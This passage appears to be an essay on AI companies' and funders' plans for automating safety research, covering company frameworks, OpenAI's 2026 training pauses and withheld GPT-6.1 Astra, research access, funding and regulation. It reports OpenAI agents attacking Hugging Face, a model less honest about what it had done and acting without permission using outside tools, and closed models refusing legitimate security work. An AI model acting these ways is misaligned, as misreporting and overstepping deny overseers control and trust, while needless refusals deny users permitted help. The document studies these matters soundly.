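Bowman argues that in the first chapter, when AI can't yet replace human remote workers, Anthropic should stay close to the frontier, contain its models well enough that they couldn't do serious harm even if they tried, and have tests for each level of danger ready before models reach it. It should also prepare to pause, because planning could decide whether a pause is a recoverable setback or ruins the company. In the second chapter, AI is about as good as human researchers and does much of the remaining alignment work, while people try to understand that work well enough to judge how it is going. Bowman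 lists no tasks for the third chapter, when AI is broadly superhuman, because the most important decisions will probably have been made by then.

Critics of the post said it listed things a company should do well without explaining how. One commenter pointed out that it called for solving alignment perfectly by the end of the second chapter but named no concrete research bets that people were already testing. The same commenter thought Anthropic should plan to avoid building substantially superhuman AI for years and use human-level systems to help buy that time. The first criticism seems fair, because a checklist can keep people from forgetting a task but can't make the task possible.

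Bowman also proposes a good test of safety commitments, called the LeCun Test after an AI researcher known for dismissing fears about AI. Suppose another company adopts the policy and puts someone in charge who thinks the worries are mostly nonsense. The policy passes if the company would still behave safely, or at least fail in a way everyone could see. A promise to "devote substantial resources to safety" fails this test, while a promise to devote 20% of the company's research processor-hours to safety this quarter, counted by an outside auditor, comes much closer to passing.

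Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) advises a hypothetical responsible developer to scale up aggressively until AI meaningfully accelerates AI research. Until then, the developer should spend most of its safety resources on preparation, mainly raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to obtain safety research from AI, and preparing extreme security. Clymer also considers having the developer eventually hand safety research over to trustworthy AIs, help bring about a long coordinated pause, or even destroy itself as a company.

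Clymer's plan is closest to the strategy as a whole because it prepares directly for handing research over to AI. Google DeepMind's approach is easier to use if that handover never happens. None of the three plans commits a company to a particular share of AI labour.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows what can happen when an "anytime" measure isn't ready. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then had to go through the affected research jobs one by one. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra, its most dangerous new model, were still paused because OpenAI hadn't yet moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI sensibly moved safety and alignment work first, but researchers wouldn't have had to wait if the secure environments had already existed.

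### The model OpenAI didn't release

In the same August announcement, OpenAI required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It had already paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, when OpenAI restarted it after setting higher safety and security requirements for it. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could block the company's own staff from using the model.

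*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

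This is good evidence that a leading company can act on a safety standard even when that means losing a product. Having the standard beforehand probably helped, since the staff could argue about whether the model met it instead of whether to have one. The two faults also matter a great deal for automated safety research, because someone who uses an agent to run experiments needs to know what it really did and that it stayed within its instructions.

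But it was a fairly easy test of OpenAI's resolve. The company had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it still had a strong product to sell. It also kept developing more capable models, and Epoch AI was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Outsiders can't check how close GPT-6.1 Astra came to passing. The test would be harder if the model were far ahead of the company's other products and a rival were about to release something similar.

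In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). The clause makes commercial sense, but it lets OpenAI lower its standard when competition is strongest.

The companies also disagree about when to slow down. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI announced its August pauses days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on. Both companies were preparing to go public, and a standard that applies to only one of them gives the other a chance to get ahead.

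The GPT-6.1 decision was about release. Automated safety research will mostly happen inside companies, perhaps with models they never release, so the evaluation before internal use may be the more important precedent.

### Access for outside researchers

Outside researchers may lose access to the best models, for example if the leading company keeps its best system for itself. Cotra thinks this is more likely if the company's rivals are far behind, because it could then give up some sales and use the system to extend its lead. Close competition would make holding back much harder, since investors want revenue. But even a small lead may grow when AI speeds up AI research. If two companies are on the same accelerating path, one month apart, that month represents more and more progress.

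Companies already release some abilities selectively. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, with most paying customers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. There are good reasons for this, but a safety group may need to be approved for access before a model comes out.

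Even when researchers have access to a model, it may refuse to do the work. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that closed models failed to help Hugging Face defend itself against OpenAI's agents, so the company used GLM 5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. The newsletter's team had a similar problem when Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request for a security scan. Safety researchers who study attacks or deception can expect similar problems, in addition to models that object to the research itself.

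An access agreement could deal with most of these problems in advance. It would need to specify how long the outside group must wait for a new model after the company's own staff get it, how much the group can use the model, and at what price. It should also cover which safeguards the company will lift for approved work and whether the group can publish results the company doesn't like. Negotiations could easily take months, so it is better to start early. The company may still break the agreement when computing power becomes scarce, so a group shouldn't depend on a single company.

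Anthropic has announced a plan to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company. They would see internal processes and data comparable to what the company's own risk assessment teams see, and would check safety practices and report incidents. This could help outsiders notice when the period of near-human-level AI begins, but it wouldn't by itself give them AI labour for their own research.

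Some programmes provide computing power. Fellows at MATS and Anthropic get up to about $16,000 of computing a month, which is enough for one person to learn how to direct agents. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with £15 million, offers research grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon Web Services added up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. If researchers could spend those credits on agents like those in Anthropic's $18,000 April experiment, they could run roughly 350 experiments of that size. The credits are generous for academics but are a small fraction of the $100 million that Hobbhahn wants funders to put into single projects.

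### Money that can move quickly

A funder could have plenty of money but no quick way to spend it. At Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, Cotra said that a fairly junior employee usually finds a grant opportunity and convinces a manager, who convinces someone more senior, through two to four layers of approval. This process is reasonable for hiring a few researchers, but if the right decision were suddenly to spend a billion dollars on one kind of automated research, nobody would want a junior employee to make it. Cotra doesn't know what the right procedure would be.

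Wiblin imagined being one of the donors and hesitating for a long time. A donor who spends $10 billion on a false alarm has nothing left for the real one and looks foolish. Committing money in smaller steps would make that fear less paralysing, though it wouldn't remove it, because donors would risk much less on the first alarm. The funder could agree beforehand that if agents pass a certain test, two named people can approve the first $20 million within a week. If independent reviewers find the results useful, the next payment could be $100 million.

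Funders could use the regular tests Cotra recommends to decide when to spend. Cotra would also steer grants towards fields where AI does well. A policy group could give each new model five questions the group has already answered and have someone grade the reports without knowing who wrote them. Epoch AI's test of models on its own work shows that such tests are practical and that their results can differ a lot from benchmark scores.

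When Cotra spoke, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries, though the organisation also paid for many grantees' AI subscriptions. Cotra would like it to track AI spending separately and ask whether the share is rising fast enough. A funder that spends 2% of its budget on AI labour and wants to reach 50% in four years has to more than double the share every year, to about 4%, 10%, 22% and then 50%. If the share were still 3% after two years, the funder would notice only if it tracked that spending separately.

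**Hedging against price rises.** AI labour could become far more expensive during crunch time, so Cotra suggests that funders hold investments that gain value when computing power does, such as shares in the chip maker Nvidia. Suppose a funder has saved $100 million and the price of computing power triples. If it held only cash, it can now buy as much computing power as $33 million did before. If it had put half into shares that also tripled, it can buy as much as $67 million did.

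Shares may not closely follow the price of computing power, though, and the funder could lose a lot if AI companies disappoint investors. In that case it would probably need less AI labour too, so the loss is partly the price of insurance. Less obviously, a safety funder whose savings depend on an AI boom has a financial reason to oppose slowing AI down. The funder would be wise to let people without a stake in the investments decide which policies to support.

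A funder could also buy processors, rent them to businesses in ordinary times, and take them back for safety research during crunch time. Rising computing prices wouldn't affect the funder then, but it would still need an agreement with a developer to run the developer's latest model on them, and the developer might refuse to let the model leave its own data centres. Openly available models avoid this problem, though they are usually weaker than the best closed ones. For most funders, owning shares and having an access agreement looks simpler than running a data centre.

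### Governments

Cotra thinks governments should be working especially hard to adopt AI, because many small bureaucratic obstacles make this harder for them than for companies. Otherwise, regulators may work much more slowly than the companies they oversee. An official who has to read a 300-page safety report in a week could use AI to find the weak claims, but only if her department has already approved a system for confidential documents. Departments can start now on the slow, dull work of approving one.

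The regulators would still need technical experts. Cotra asks what would count as safety research if a law required companies to use half their computing power for safety. Auditors might have to go from team to team asking people what they were working on, and governments don't currently have people with the technical knowledge to do that.

Even well-known work can be hard to classify as either safety or capabilities research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was alignment research, but it also made language models much more useful and easier to sell. A monitoring system protects the public, but it may also let a company run its agents with less human supervision and so develop capabilities faster. If the law favored work labeled "safety", companies would apply the label to as much of their work as they could.

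Dean and Larsen want companies to prove they are keeping to a ceiling on capabilities research. Such a ceiling requires someone to decide which projects count as capabilities research. A cautious regulator could count doubtful projects unless the company shows otherwise, though this would discourage some useful safety work that has commercial benefits. Governments could begin by collecting real examples from companies and publishing how they would classify each one, well before the classifications affect any company's budget.

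Lawmakers have mostly started with transparency. Cotra points out that it is the focus of two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, including protections for employees who report problems. Cotra would rather see companies publish signs of rapid progress than report them only to a government office of 10 or 50 people, who might struggle to interpret them and to convince anyone else. If the data were public, outside experts could debate them, and any sceptics who changed their minds would carry weight. Companies have reasons to keep some of the data confidential, so governments may get more detail than the public.

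Governments can also pay for safety research directly. The UK's Alignment Project is useful partly because it brings in researchers from outside the AI companies. By February 2026, about seven months after its launch, it had grown to £27 million with help from partners including OpenAI, and had announced its first grants. Seven months is quick for a public research fund, but it would use up more than half of a one-year window. A government could shorten the delay by approving applicants in advance and leaving only the final payment until it knows which problems agents can work on.

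### Whether the plans excuse racing

Critics object that companies justify hurrying to build the most capable models by saying they need them to do the best safety research. When rivals do the same, less time is left for that research. Critics also say that the promised shift of AI labour to safety always lies in the future.

The company plans give the critics some support. Bowman writes that "staying close to the frontier is perhaps our top priority" in the first chapter, though he makes this subject to potentially very demanding safety constraints. Clymer's imaginary developer also scales aggressively at first. The reasoning is plausible, because a company with no advanced models can't study them or influence how others build them. But several companies can't all stay ahead of one another, so they can't all make the world safer this way.

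Cotra argues that using AI for safety is compatible with pausing right before AI research takes off, and that it gives people something useful to do during the pause. This answers the claim that the strategy requires racing. Cotra hopes for such a pause because 12 months is too little time to get everything in order. However, Cotra also thinks that people who take this view may often decide to push capabilities a little further, because slightly better systems would help more with defence. A company could repeat that argument after every model, and each step would look reasonable.

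The critics are right about companies that make open-ended promises, but much less so about the strategy itself. A funder that prepares to make grants faster, or a government that trains auditors, is not racing to build more capable AI. OpenAI now supports international work on deciding when and how development should slow or stop, and Anthropic's chief executive has also called for slowing frontier development. Both positions would be more convincing if the companies named the evidence that would make them stop and let outsiders check it.

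Companies also have less reason than in 2024 to race for better models to help with safety research. Agents can already make progress on alignment problems that a computer can score, and companies could give them more of that work without a new generation of models. If Anthropic doubled the share of computing power that went to safety in July, its other research would lose about 6% of its computing power. A company that says it needs better models for safety research should first explain why it isn't using its current models more for that work.
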